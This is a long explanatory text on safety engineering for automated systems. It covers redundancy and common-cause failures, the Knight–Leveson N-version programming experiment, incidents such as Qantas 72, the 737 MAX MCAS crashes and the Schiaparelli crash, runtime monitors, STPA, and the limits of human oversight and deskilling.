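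Lightning, a burst pipe or a mistake in shared software can make all three channels fail together. If 1 per cent of failures are **common-cause failures** like these, they happen about once in a million hours, 33 times as often as the independent double failures. Making each channel ten times as reliable would cut independent double failures a hundredfold but common-cause failures only tenfold, and a fourth channel wouldn't reduce common-cause failures at all. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triple system.

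The figure of 3 in 100 million also assumes that a broken channel is working again within the hour, which is unlikely in flight. If broken channels stay broken for the rest of a ten-hour flight, the chance of losing two is about 3 in a million per flight, or an average of 3 in 10 million per hour.

### How airliners guard against shared causes

A computer with two channels can detect a disagreement but can't tell which channel is wrong. A third channel lets it compare the outputs and reject the odd one out, for example by using the middle value. If three sensors measure the same angle as 4, 4 and 50 degrees, the middle value is 4, whereas the average is about 19.

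Two channels are still useful as a **command and monitor pair**. One computer moves a control surface while the other independently calculates the same command. If the results differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the pair disconnects and another pair takes over. Knight and Leveson describe a version of this on the Airbus A310, where two different programs on separate microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing. Disconnection was acceptable in that system because the crew had procedures for landing without slats or flaps.

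Identical computers can have identical design mistakes, so manufacturers also make some of the channels different. The Airbus A320 has two types of computer that can control its pitch, with different processors and software. In the Boeing 777, each of the three main flight computers contains three makes of processor. Manufacturers also route wires and hydraulic pipes along separate paths so that one fire or explosion is less likely to cut them all.

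### Do separately written programs fail independently?

Hardware parts that wear out tend to fail at different times, so spare copies help a lot. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that this benefit doesn't automatically carry over to software, because a design mistake is present from the start in every copy of the program. Separate teams could write different versions of the program and have the versions vote, but this achieves very high reliability only if the teams make different mistakes.

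Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with the others. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out mistakes the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already run several million tests.

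Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Given each program's failure rate, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs if their failures had been independent.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees, but forgot to test for 180 degrees. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so keeping the teams apart was not enough to prevent shared faults.

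Voting still helped. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a group of three failed on about 40, according to Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on about 1 in a million.

The *Reply* answered Algirdas Avizienis, a prominent advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students. These critics argued that the programmers had worked too casually and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their later experiment, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same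 input. They found no sign that the UCLA experiment had tested for independence. In a NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by a process much like the one at UCLA, failures were also not independent.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic argued that a group of three programs gives a wrong result only if two make the same error, because when all three results differ, the vote has no majority and the system can detect a problem. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no result when it needs to give one has failed. Which definition makes sense depends on whether the machine can safely wait. An aircraft in flight cannot wait for its computers to agree, but a train can stop at a red signal. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals near Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the results differed.

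Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of separately written programs to estimate how often they will fail together, as they might for separate motors. The experiment used small programs of about 300 to 1,000 lines, so its numbers don't apply directly to an airliner. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that voting between programs is useless.

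Language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and people have started to experiment with generating many programs from one specification, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Cost was a major obstacle to the method, but cheaper programs can still share mistakes. Versions from one model, or from several models trained on much the same code, could well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

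### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when its computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost 650 feet (about 200 metres), and almost everyone without a seat belt hit the ceiling. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

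The aircraft had three units that supplied flight data, including the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wings. An aircraft stalls if this angle is too large, so the flight computers push the nose down to reduce it. One unit had started to send out brief false values, or spikes, and the other two worked normally throughout the flight. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, explains how the false values got through:

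1. The flight computers compared the angles from all three units. Normally they used the average of units 1 and 2.
2. If either of those two differed sharply from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.
3. Unit 1 produced spikes 1.2 seconds apart, so another false value was present when the computers went back to using live data.
4. The computers responded to the false angle with a nose-down command that lasted less than two seconds.

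A rule that always used the middle value would have rejected the spikes, although averaging sensors on opposite sides of the aircraft evens out the effect of sideways airflow. The redundancy failed because every flight computer of that type used the same flawed rule for combining the data.

The faulty unit had probably labelled one measurement as another, so that a height, for example, could be sent as an angle. It marked the false angles as valid, and its built-in tests could not detect this kind of fault. Airbus had reviewed, simulated and tested the control system in the early 1990s without finding the weakness, and later redesigned the rule.

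The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous, not catastrophic. This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, which the ATSB judged to be within the permitted range. The usual limit is 1 event in 10 million flight hours, but one event in 28 million hours is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate of up to about 1.7 in 10 million. The record alone is therefore not enough to establish that the aircraft met the limit.

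### The JetBlue upset and the suspected radiation effect

Another Airbus, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, dropped its nose by itself on 30 October 2025 while at 35,000 feet in smooth air with the autopilot on. The dive probably happened during a switch from one elevator aileron computer to another and lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, BEA. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries and the crew diverted to Tampa.

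On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to replace or modify the computer on about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the Airbus airliners in service. US and European regulators made the change compulsory the same day, and the European order required it before the next passenger flight. The fix for most aircraft was to return to an earlier version of the software. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 1,000 older jets would need new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

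Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the computer. According to *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, the Belgian space-weather centre, Airbus had tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out everything except radiation. The centre thinks a cosmic ray, a fast particle from outside the solar system, is a more likely cause than the Sun, because no burst of solar particles was under way that day.

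Investigators have not confirmed either explanation. The preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), says that Airbus identified a concern with the computer's software design as a possible contributing factor. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists a malfunction of the computer as a possible contributing factor. Neither document mentions radiation. Airbus reached its explanation by elimination, which works only if the real cause was among those it tested. A particle strike can also be impossible to prove afterwards, because the computer may soon overwrite the corrupted data.

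It is also unclear whether a particle strike affected Qantas 72, because the ATSB had too little evidence to decide. The Belgian centre writes that the ATSB considered a strike extremely unlikely, which goes further than the ATSB's finding.

If a particle did corrupt the JetBlue computer, redundancy should have contained the error, since one particle normally affects only one channel. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) guesses that the new software included a function that the other channel didn't check, and that it had too little protection against corrupted data. Daniels helped write landing gear software for the Airbus A380 that kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with its 0s and 1s swapped. If one copy changed, the program could restore it from the other two.

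Radiation can weaken redundancy even if no particle hits two computers at once. In November 2025, a solar storm raised the radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level. If radiation caused all the failures in the three-channel example, a tenfold rise in each channel's failure rate would make double failures 100 times as common.

The JetBlue flight lost much less height than the Qantas one, but its fault could have had worse consequences. EASA warned that, at worst, the fault could move the elevator far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Thousands of aircraft ran the same software, which was therefore also a common cause of failure, so one brief dive led to changes across the fleet.

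### What a machine can do after a failure

A machine with a **safe state**, a condition in which it does no further harm, needs less redundancy because it can stop. A rover on Mars can park and wait for instructions from Earth. It must still keep its electronics warm and its battery charged, so the computer that controls the heaters has to keep working after the wheels stop.

Freezing a surgical robot is safe only for a short time, because the patient keeps breathing, any bleeding continues, and an instrument may be gripping tissue. The surgical team has to open the instrument's jaws, withdraw the instruments and move the arms away before the surgeon can finish by hand. A bone-milling robot is easier to stop, because the half-finished cavity keeps its shape.

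An airliner has no such state in the air. Its automatic landing system must be fail-operational if the pilots cannot see to take over near the ground. Its fly-by-wire computers must also keep working as equipment fails. Airbus designs them to step down through stages called **control laws**, each of which needs fewer working parts than the one before. The table gives a simplified version for the A320.

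| Control law | What the computers do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Steady the aircraft and apply all the flight limits | Enough sensors and computers work and agree |
| Alternate | Keep steadying the aircraft but drop or weaken some limits, including stall protection | Several sensors or computers have failed |
| Direct | Move the surfaces in proportion to the stick, without limits | Further failures |
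| Mechanical backup | Nothing; the pilots use the rudder pedals and a trim wheel | All the flight control computers have stopped |

The mechanical backup gives the crew time to restart the computers. The stages let a damaged aircraft keep flying, but they remove protection when the crew is already dealing with a failure. In 2009, the crew of Air France 447 stalled their aircraft after blocked speed sensors caused it to leave normal law.

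The computers must also detect bad data before they can reduce their level of control. On the Qantas flight, false angle-of-attack readings went undetected and reached the part of the program that protects against a stall.

A spacecraft landing on Mars cannot pause its descent, and it has no pilot. Perseverance was falling at about 90 metres a second when it released its parachute, roughly 2,100 metres above the ground. If its computer had then needed 30 seconds to restart, the spacecraft would have fallen 2,700 metres at that speed. A backup computer therefore has to be running already, with an up-to-date estimate of the spacecraft's height and speed.

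### Runtime monitors

Engineers can also limit the harm from a controller too complex to test completely, such as one trained on data, by adding a **runtime monitor**. This is a simple, separately tested program that checks the controller's behavior and switches to a backup before the machine breaks a safety limit. The F-16's ground-collision system does much the same job for a human pilot, and the X-62A's automatic limits did it for controllers trained on data.

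Before the monitor allows a command, it calculates where the machine could be, and how fast it could be moving, by the next check, because a machine that is safe now may be beyond recovery by then. It allows the command only if the backup could recover from every one of those possible positions and speeds. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, while recovery is still possible.

Suppose a drone is descending at 10 metres a second and its backup controller can slow it at 5 metres per second squared. It needs *v*²/(2*a*), or 10 metres, to stop. If detecting the danger and starting the recovery takes half a second, the drone falls another 5 metres. With a margin of 3 metres, the monitor has to switch to the backup at a height of 18 metres.

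If the height sensor reads 4 metres too high, the drone is actually at 14 metres when the monitor switches to the backup. It needs 15 metres to avoid a crash, so it hits the ground at about 3 metres a second even though the monitor and the backup both followed their rules. A larger margin would prevent this crash but cause more unnecessary switches. Giving the monitor its own sensor would help more, as long as the same conditions don't cause errors in both sensors.

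Some dangers are much harder to detect than low altitude. A monitor on a surgical robot can stop an instrument that presses too hard or leaves a permitted area. It can't prevent the robot from cutting the wrong duct unless it can distinguish between the ducts, which is the difficult judgement that engineers needed learned software to make.

Where the danger is easy to measure, a monitor can greatly reduce what engineers have to prove about the controller. Suppose a learned controller puts the aircraft in danger once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to rescue it once in a million such cases. The aircraft would then crash once in a billion hours. Engineers could confirm the controller's rate with about 3,000 hours of testing without a dangerous event, but they would still need about 3 million successful rescues, most of them probably simulated, to confirm the failure rate of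 the monitor and backup. But if the monitor also fails in 1 per cent of the situations where the controller fails, the aircraft will crash about once in 100,000 hours, 10,000 times as often.

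## Failures caused by wrong design assumptions

Spare computers and runtime monitors protect a machine against parts that stop working. They help much less against a **specification error**, where every part meets its specification but the specification is wrong for the situation.

An autopilot's altitude hold shows how a wrong design assumption differs from other faults. If the pressure sensor sticks, a mechanic can replace it. If a programmer mistypes a number in the formula that converts pressure to height, a reviewer can find the error by comparing the program with the specification. But if the specification leaves out any correction for the weather, the autopilot will fly about 80 metres too low when the air pressure drops by 10 hectopascals, as it often does when a storm approaches. The sensor is still accurate, and the program matches the specification and will pass every test based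 on it.

Real accidents often combine these faults. On Qantas 72, one unit sent false data and a badly chosen rule let the data through.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found during design that the larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. It changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS, software that lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface on the tail.

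According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS originally operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to start it. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

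Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted activation, correct it and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim motor. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume a response within three seconds. Boeing rated an unwanted activation as "major" based on these assumptions.

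The rating had large consequences. On the FAA's current scale, a major failure is allowed to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. A catastrophic rating would also have made it very hard to justify relying on one sensor under the FAA's rule on single failures.

As a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than its right one. The captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and the speed and height readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Bellamy (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators blamed an improperly aligned sensor, among other causes.

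Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots reversed the movement, and MCAS pushed again. This happened more than 20 times in one six-minute period. The crew did not fully reverse the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

When a pilot only partly reverses each activation, the remaining errors add up. For example, if each activation moves the stabiliser by 2 degrees and the pilot reverses only 1.5 (invented numbers), the stabiliser is 2 degrees out of place after four activations, as if the pilot had not responded to one of them.

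A different crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several activations, the captain switched off the trim motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. Pilots could therefore respond as Boeing expected, but more slowly than it had assumed.

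On 10 March 2019, shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the reading from the right sensor. Four months earlier, the FAA had told pilots to respond to such a fault by switching off the trim motor and leaving it off. The crew apparently switched it off after MCAS had activated twice, but the stabiliser was still out of position, and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. Flight data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two 737 MAX accidents to 346.

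A different simulator test might have exposed the wrong assumption. Boeing had asked pilots to deal with an unwanted activation, but it simulated the stabiliser's movement directly, without a false angle of attack. The pilots therefore felt the nose drop without the shaking column or conflicting speed and height readings. Starting the test with a faulty sensor would have set off all these warnings together and shown whether pilots could still pick out the right procedure.

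The FAA accepted Boeing's safety analysis. The part that the NTSB reviewed did not mention the extra warnings, so the FAA saw a rating based on an incomplete test. But the FAA shares responsibility for the mistake, because Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, which gave manufacturers no clear instructions about multiple warnings. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* seems to take a harsher view of Boeing, since one heading in its chapter on MCAS reads "A Plan to Downplay MCAS". AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) reports that nobody had told pilots how to respond quickly when the system malfunctioned.

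Boeing's redesign makes MCAS compare the readings from both sensors. Air101 (2019) reports that Dan Elwell, the FAA's deputy administrator, told Congress that MCAS would not operate if the readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it would activate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. In the two accidents, the readings differed by 20 and 59 degrees, far above that limit. Two sensors are enough for this check because pilots can fly normally with MCAS off.

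### Schiaparelli's altitude below ground

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent the Schiaparelli lander to Mars in 2016 to test its landing method before a later rover mission. The lander crashed, and Tolker-Nielsen's *ExoMars 2016* (2017), the inquiry's public report, attributes the crash to several wrong assumptions about one motion sensor.

The designers did not expect the lander to rotate faster than the sensor could measure. One of their simulations had produced a rate of about 150 degrees a second, and they thought the sensor's limit was far enough above that. They also believed the sensor's overload signal would last only 15 milliseconds if it reached its limit.

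On 19 October 2016, the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung back and forth about 2.5 times a second. It briefly rotated too fast for the sensor to measure, and the sensor sent the overload signal.

While the overload signal lasted, the navigation software kept adding rotation at the sensor's maximum rate, 150 degrees a second, to its estimate of which way the lander was pointing. A 15-millisecond signal would have caused an error of about 2 degrees. The signal lasted far longer, and the error reached about 165 degrees, which would take 1.1 seconds at that rate. According to the software's estimate, the lander was now almost upside down.

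The lander's radar later measured the distance to the ground correctly. To convert this distance into an altitude, the software in effect multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so from a distance of 3.7 kilometres the software calculated that the lander was 3.6 kilometres below the surface.

The software detected that the radar and the motion sensor disagreed. After more than five seconds it used the radar data anyway, because the designers had reasoned that landing was impossible without radar. They had planned for a faulty radar but not for a wrong estimate of the lander's orientation.

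The negative altitude was below the height for releasing the parachute, so the lander released it immediately, about 3.7 kilometres up. The planned release height was between 1.2 and 0.6 kilometres, according to Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing*.

The thrusters then fired for 3 seconds instead of about 30. The software was designed to turn them off when the lander's total energy, calculated from its height and speed, fell below a set limit. At the estimated height of 3.6 kilometres below ground, the energy from height was about −13,000 joules per kilogram, so the lander would have had to fall at more than 160 metres a second for the total to rise above zero. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the software also turned on the equipment meant for use after landing while the lander was still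 falling. The lander hit the ground at about 540 kilometres an hour.

A rule that altitude can't be negative would have exposed the error, as would a rule that a lander can't drop 3.7 kilometres in a second. The radar echoes were another clue, because a radar pointing at the sky would not receive echoes from the ground. The inquiry board thought that Schiaparelli might still have landed safely if its software had used the radar to correct its estimate of the lander's orientation. The engineers could also have found the problem earlier, but when the sensor was delivered, nobody measured how long its overload signal lasted.

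The board found no evidence that the sensor was faulty, and ESA specialists concluded that "the software performed as expected". The program had a sign error, which the programmers had copied from the design they were given, but later tests showed that it had not contributed to the crash.

Tolker-Nielsen adds that Schiaparelli would probably have landed if the overload signal had lasted only 15 milliseconds. The engineers would then probably never have found the other weaknesses, and the design would have looked much sounder than it was.

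### Ingenuity over smooth sand

The helicopter Ingenuity, which travelled to Mars with Perseverance, also depended on an estimate of its own motion. It estimated its speed by using a downward-pointing camera to track rocks and other features. If the direction to a feature changes by 0.01 radians (about half a degree) in a tenth of a second when the helicopter is 12 metres up, the helicopter is moving sideways at about 12 × 0.01/0.1, or 1.2 metres a second.

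JPL's engineers assumed that the ground would be flat and pebbly. This was reasonable for a test programme of up to five flights in 30 days, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). But Ingenuity flew for almost three years and eventually reached an area of steep, smooth sand ripples.

SpaceNews reports that the helicopter's navigation system began to have problems on Flight 70. On Flight 71 it triggered an emergency landing, and the helicopter touched down while moving sideways at about 2.5 metres a second, five times the speed its designers had allowed for. The helicopter appeared undamaged. On 18 January 2024, the team sent it on a short vertical flight to find out where it was.

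About 20 seconds after take-off, the software could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter was back on the ground by 32 seconds, most likely moving sideways at high speed again. Motion estimates can go wrong quickly without a view of the ground. For example, an error of 0.2 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration would build up to a speed error of 2.4 metres a second over those 12 seconds.

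All four rotor blades broke. The engineers think the hard landing tilted the helicopter so quickly that the blades bent beyond their limits, although they can't rule out fatigue or hidden damage from Flight 71. They also consider the lack of surface texture the most likely cause of the navigation failure, but they haven't proven it.

Comparing the planned route with the kind of ground Ingenuity's navigation system needed could have revealed the danger beforehand. According to NASA, Flight 70 crossed the widest stretch of sandy, almost featureless ground the helicopter had flown over. By the last flight, the check probably would not have helped much, because Ingenuity was already in the sand and could leave only by flying.

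Ingenuity made 72 flights and travelled more than 30 times as far as planned. Keeping it over the pebbly ground it was designed for might have saved it, but the team would have learned less. Because no one was at risk and the helicopter had long since done its job, the team could reasonably accept a danger that would have been unacceptable on an airliner.

### Leveson's argument and the case for conventional analysis

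Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, argues that engineers too often treat safety as preventing parts from failing. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she writes that most losses involving software today come from wrong or incomplete requirements. She cites her own 2012 book and a 1992 paper for this claim, so it needs newer evidence, but it fits these three cases well.

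In her view, accidents happen when the controls on a system are too weak to keep it within safe limits. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of the system's current state. If the model is wrong, the controller can do harm even when it works as designed. MCAS acted on a false angle-of-attack reading, and Schiaparelli fired its thrusters based on a false altitude estimate.

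Managers and regulators are controllers too, and their models can also be wrong. The FAA approved MCAS based on a hazard rating that left out most of the warnings. Schiaparelli's managers were short of money and had to meet a launch window that opens every 26 months. Tolker-Nielsen writes that this pressure made shortcuts possible in how the lander would handle faults. More reliable parts would not have fixed either problem.

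Leveson's method, called STPA, has four steps. Applied to MCAS, it might go like this:

1. Name the losses and the dangerous states that lead to them, such as an aircraft pitching down near the ground.
2. Draw the control loops, including the sensors, MCAS, the pilots, the manufacturer and the regulator.
3. List the commands that could be dangerous, such as moving the stabiliser nose-down when the angle of attack is normal.
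4. Work out how each command could come about, and what the other controllers would see and do at the time.

The fourth step would lead engineers to the false sensor reading and then to the warnings it would set off in the cockpit.

Engineers who defend the older methods can argue, with good evidence from the official reports, that those methods would have found the same problems if used properly. The NTSB points out that US rules already required manufacturers to analyse the warnings given to the crew and the action the crew would need to take. A conventional fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes, should have shown that one bad sensor could set off MCAS. Tolker-Nielsen recommends standard techniques for future landers, such as "what if" questions and worst-case analysis. NASA already had a parachute model that often produced rotation too fast for Schiaparelli's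 sensor.

The Mars helicopter Ingenuity is even better evidence for this side of the argument. Its designers knew what kind of ground it needed, and existing methods were enough to find that out.

The two sides partly disagree about what "properly" can reasonably mean. A skilled analyst could have asked the right question with either method, but the older methods made it easy to leave out. Boeing could move on to the next hazard after assuming that pilots would respond promptly. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had warned that manufacturers had no method for estimating how likely people were to make mistakes with a particular design. Schiaparelli's engineers didn't analyse sensor overload because they didn't expect it. With STPA, analysts ask when each command would be dangerous, whether or not a part has failed. This makes such omissions less likely, but the analysts still have to be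 able to imagine the circumstances.

Direct comparisons of the methods are scarce. Leveson describes one at a fertiliser plant, where an experienced team used HAZOP, a standard method for working out what happens if a flow, pressure or temperature departs from its intended value. The team produced 436 recommendations but missed a valve requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team then applied STPA without knowing about the fire, and the researchers concluded that HAZOP had left important gaps. This evidence is useful because the plant and the fire were real, but it covers only one plant and is reported by Leveson, who developed STPA. She also says most published comparisons are weak.

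Both methods can still prevent many accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that thorough hazard analysis can rule out whole classes of accidents even when engineers can't foresee every sequence of events. For example, a rule against negative altitudes works no matter what caused the wrong number.

### Assumptions hidden in training data

Unlike Ingenuity's engineers, engineers who train a neural network often can't state the assumption that failed, because the network may depend on anything its training examples have in common, including things nobody noticed or wrote down.

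The training data for the surgical robot SRT-H leave out organs with unusual anatomy, so they contain an assumption about where the bile duct lies. The researchers documented the exclusions, so another engineer can find this assumption. It would be much harder to discover that a network also depended on the colour of the lighting or the way one operator held the tissue.

If a patient didn't fit such an assumption, a robot could move its instruments exactly as it had learned to and still cut the wrong tube. Its cameras, motors and program would all pass inspection afterwards.

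Engineers can test for some of these hidden assumptions by changing one thing at a time, such as the lighting, the background or the position of an artery, and checking whether the robot's choices change when they shouldn't. They can also record which cases they left out of the training data and have a person check for those cases before each operation. Both precautions depend on someone thinking of the right feature. Schiaparelli's designers missed a possible sensor reading even though they had a much shorter list to consider.

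Simple physical checks carry over to trained networks more easily, because engineers can write them without knowing how the network produces its output. For example, a drone's altitude can't be negative, whether a person wrote its controller or a computer trained it. Surgery has fewer rules of this kind, and engineers can't use any of them to distinguish one duct from another.

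## What human supervision can and cannot catch

When engineers can't write an automatic check for a mistake, such as a surgical robot moving to cut the wrong duct, they usually rely on a person to catch it. People call this oversight, but the word covers four different jobs.

| Job | Example | What the person must see | What the person must understand | What the person must have time to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
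| Direct control | A surgeon steering a da Vinci robot | The tissue and instruments, with little delay | The anatomy and the next step | Correct each movement while making it |
| Active monitoring, with power to intervene | A crew watching an automatic landing | The machine's behaviour and any early sign of trouble | What the machine should be doing now, and how to take over | Notice, decide and act before any harm |
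| Review before execution | JPL engineers checking a rover's route | The whole plan, and information that would expose a mistake in it | What the machine will do with the plan | Check the plan, then change or reject it |
| Review afterwards | Investigators reading a flight recorder | A reliable record of events | Why things went wrong | Correct the system before its next use |

Supervisors need to know a machine's limits as well as have the authority to stop it. The King Air crew could have taken over from Garmin Autoland, for example, but their manual left out an important limit of the system.

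One person may do all four jobs in a day. An airline captain reviews the route before departure, monitors the autopilot during the cruise, often lands by hand and reports faults afterwards. The protection a supervisor gives depends on which job they are doing when a mistake could cause harm.

### The same mistake with two seconds, two minutes or two days to act

Suppose a typing error in a flight plan will take an aircraft into a hillside hidden by cloud. The aircraft is flying at 70 metres a second, and the pilot needs five seconds to notice a problem, decide what to do and take over. The aircraft travels 350 metres in that time.

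If the first warning comes two seconds before impact, when the hill is 140 metres away, the aircraft hits it before the pilot can act. Only a system that starts the recovery earlier and on its own, like the one on the F-16, could prevent the crash.

With two minutes' warning, the pilot is 8.4 kilometres from the hill and, after taking over, still has about 8 kilometres in which to climb. The pilot has time to compare the planned height with a chart or ask a controller, but not to check the rest of the plan. A pilot who spends the two minutes working out why the plan is wrong instead of climbing will still crash.

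A dispatcher who has two days to review a route can check every height against a map, ask a colleague to repeat the check and fly the route in a simulator. That time won't help if the map leaves out a hill. JPL's engineers could correct Claude's route because they had better pictures of the ground. A reviewer may also skim a plan if the previous hundred were correct.

The five seconds are only an assumption and would be too long during an automatic landing. If the flare fails to start at 15 metres, an aircraft descending at 3.7 metres a second hits the runway about four seconds later. The pilots therefore have to watch for the flare and be ready to take over.

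### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. She was a psychologist at University College London, writing mainly about industrial plants where operators watch the instruments and take over when something goes wrong. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Designers automate the work they can specify, which includes most of the routine. They leave people with the tasks they can't work out how to automate.
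2. Skills fade without practice, especially the sense of how much to adjust something and when. A formerly skilled operator may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. Knowledge also gets harder to recall when people seldom use it.
3. Attention fades too. Citing experiments published by Mackworth in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.
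4. A person who has only been watching lacks a detailed picture of the current situation. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing.
5. The machine usually needs help when something unusual has gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill than normal, but has had less practice.

If an alarm monitors the system, someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A person also can't check a fast computer's decisions one by one as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. That judgement is a poor test of the computer's decisions if designers chose the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

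The point about attention is the hardest to apply to airliners, because Mackworth's limit concerns displays on which very little happens, while pilots also talk to controllers, check the fuel and steer around storms. The points about practice and sudden handovers apply better to flying.

Bainbridge's remedies depended on the time available to respond. If the plant can safely run on for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If the plant needs a response within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and she opposed building the plant if engineers can't make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable. In between, operators can gain time with a few actions they have practised until they can do them without having to think about them.

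She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training also has to teach general problem-solving. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

### How much practice people lose

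The records of the three pilots on Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, suggest how little hand flying a long-haul pilot may do. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' report, lists their flying over the previous six months. The captain had flown 346 hours, with 15 take-offs and 18 landings. One co-pilot had flown 204 hours, with 20 take-offs and landings in total, and the other 368 hours, with 34. If each take-off or landing involved five minutes of hand flying, each pilot had flown by hand for about 0.8 per cent of the time, and none of it at cruising height.

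These figures show that people lack practice, but not whether they have lost skill. To measure a loss of skill, researchers have to compare people's unaided work before and after they get used to a machine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors worked at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to detect growths, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

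The team looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of these before the centres adopted AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards, according to the HMP Global Learning Network. That would mean 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 16 to 105 fewer, so the size of the fall is quite uncertain.

The cause is also uncertain. All four centres adopted AI, so the study had no comparison group of doctors working without it, and any other change during those months could have affected the result. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had reduced the doctors' skill.

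The fall could be due to a change in the patients. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in people aged 60 or over as in younger people, so a younger group of patients would lower the detection rate even if the doctors were just as good. The team adjusted for age and sex, and the odds were still 31 per cent lower after the doctors had used AI. That would lower a rate of 28.4 per cent to about 21.5 per cent, so age and sex don't seem to explain the fall. The team could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

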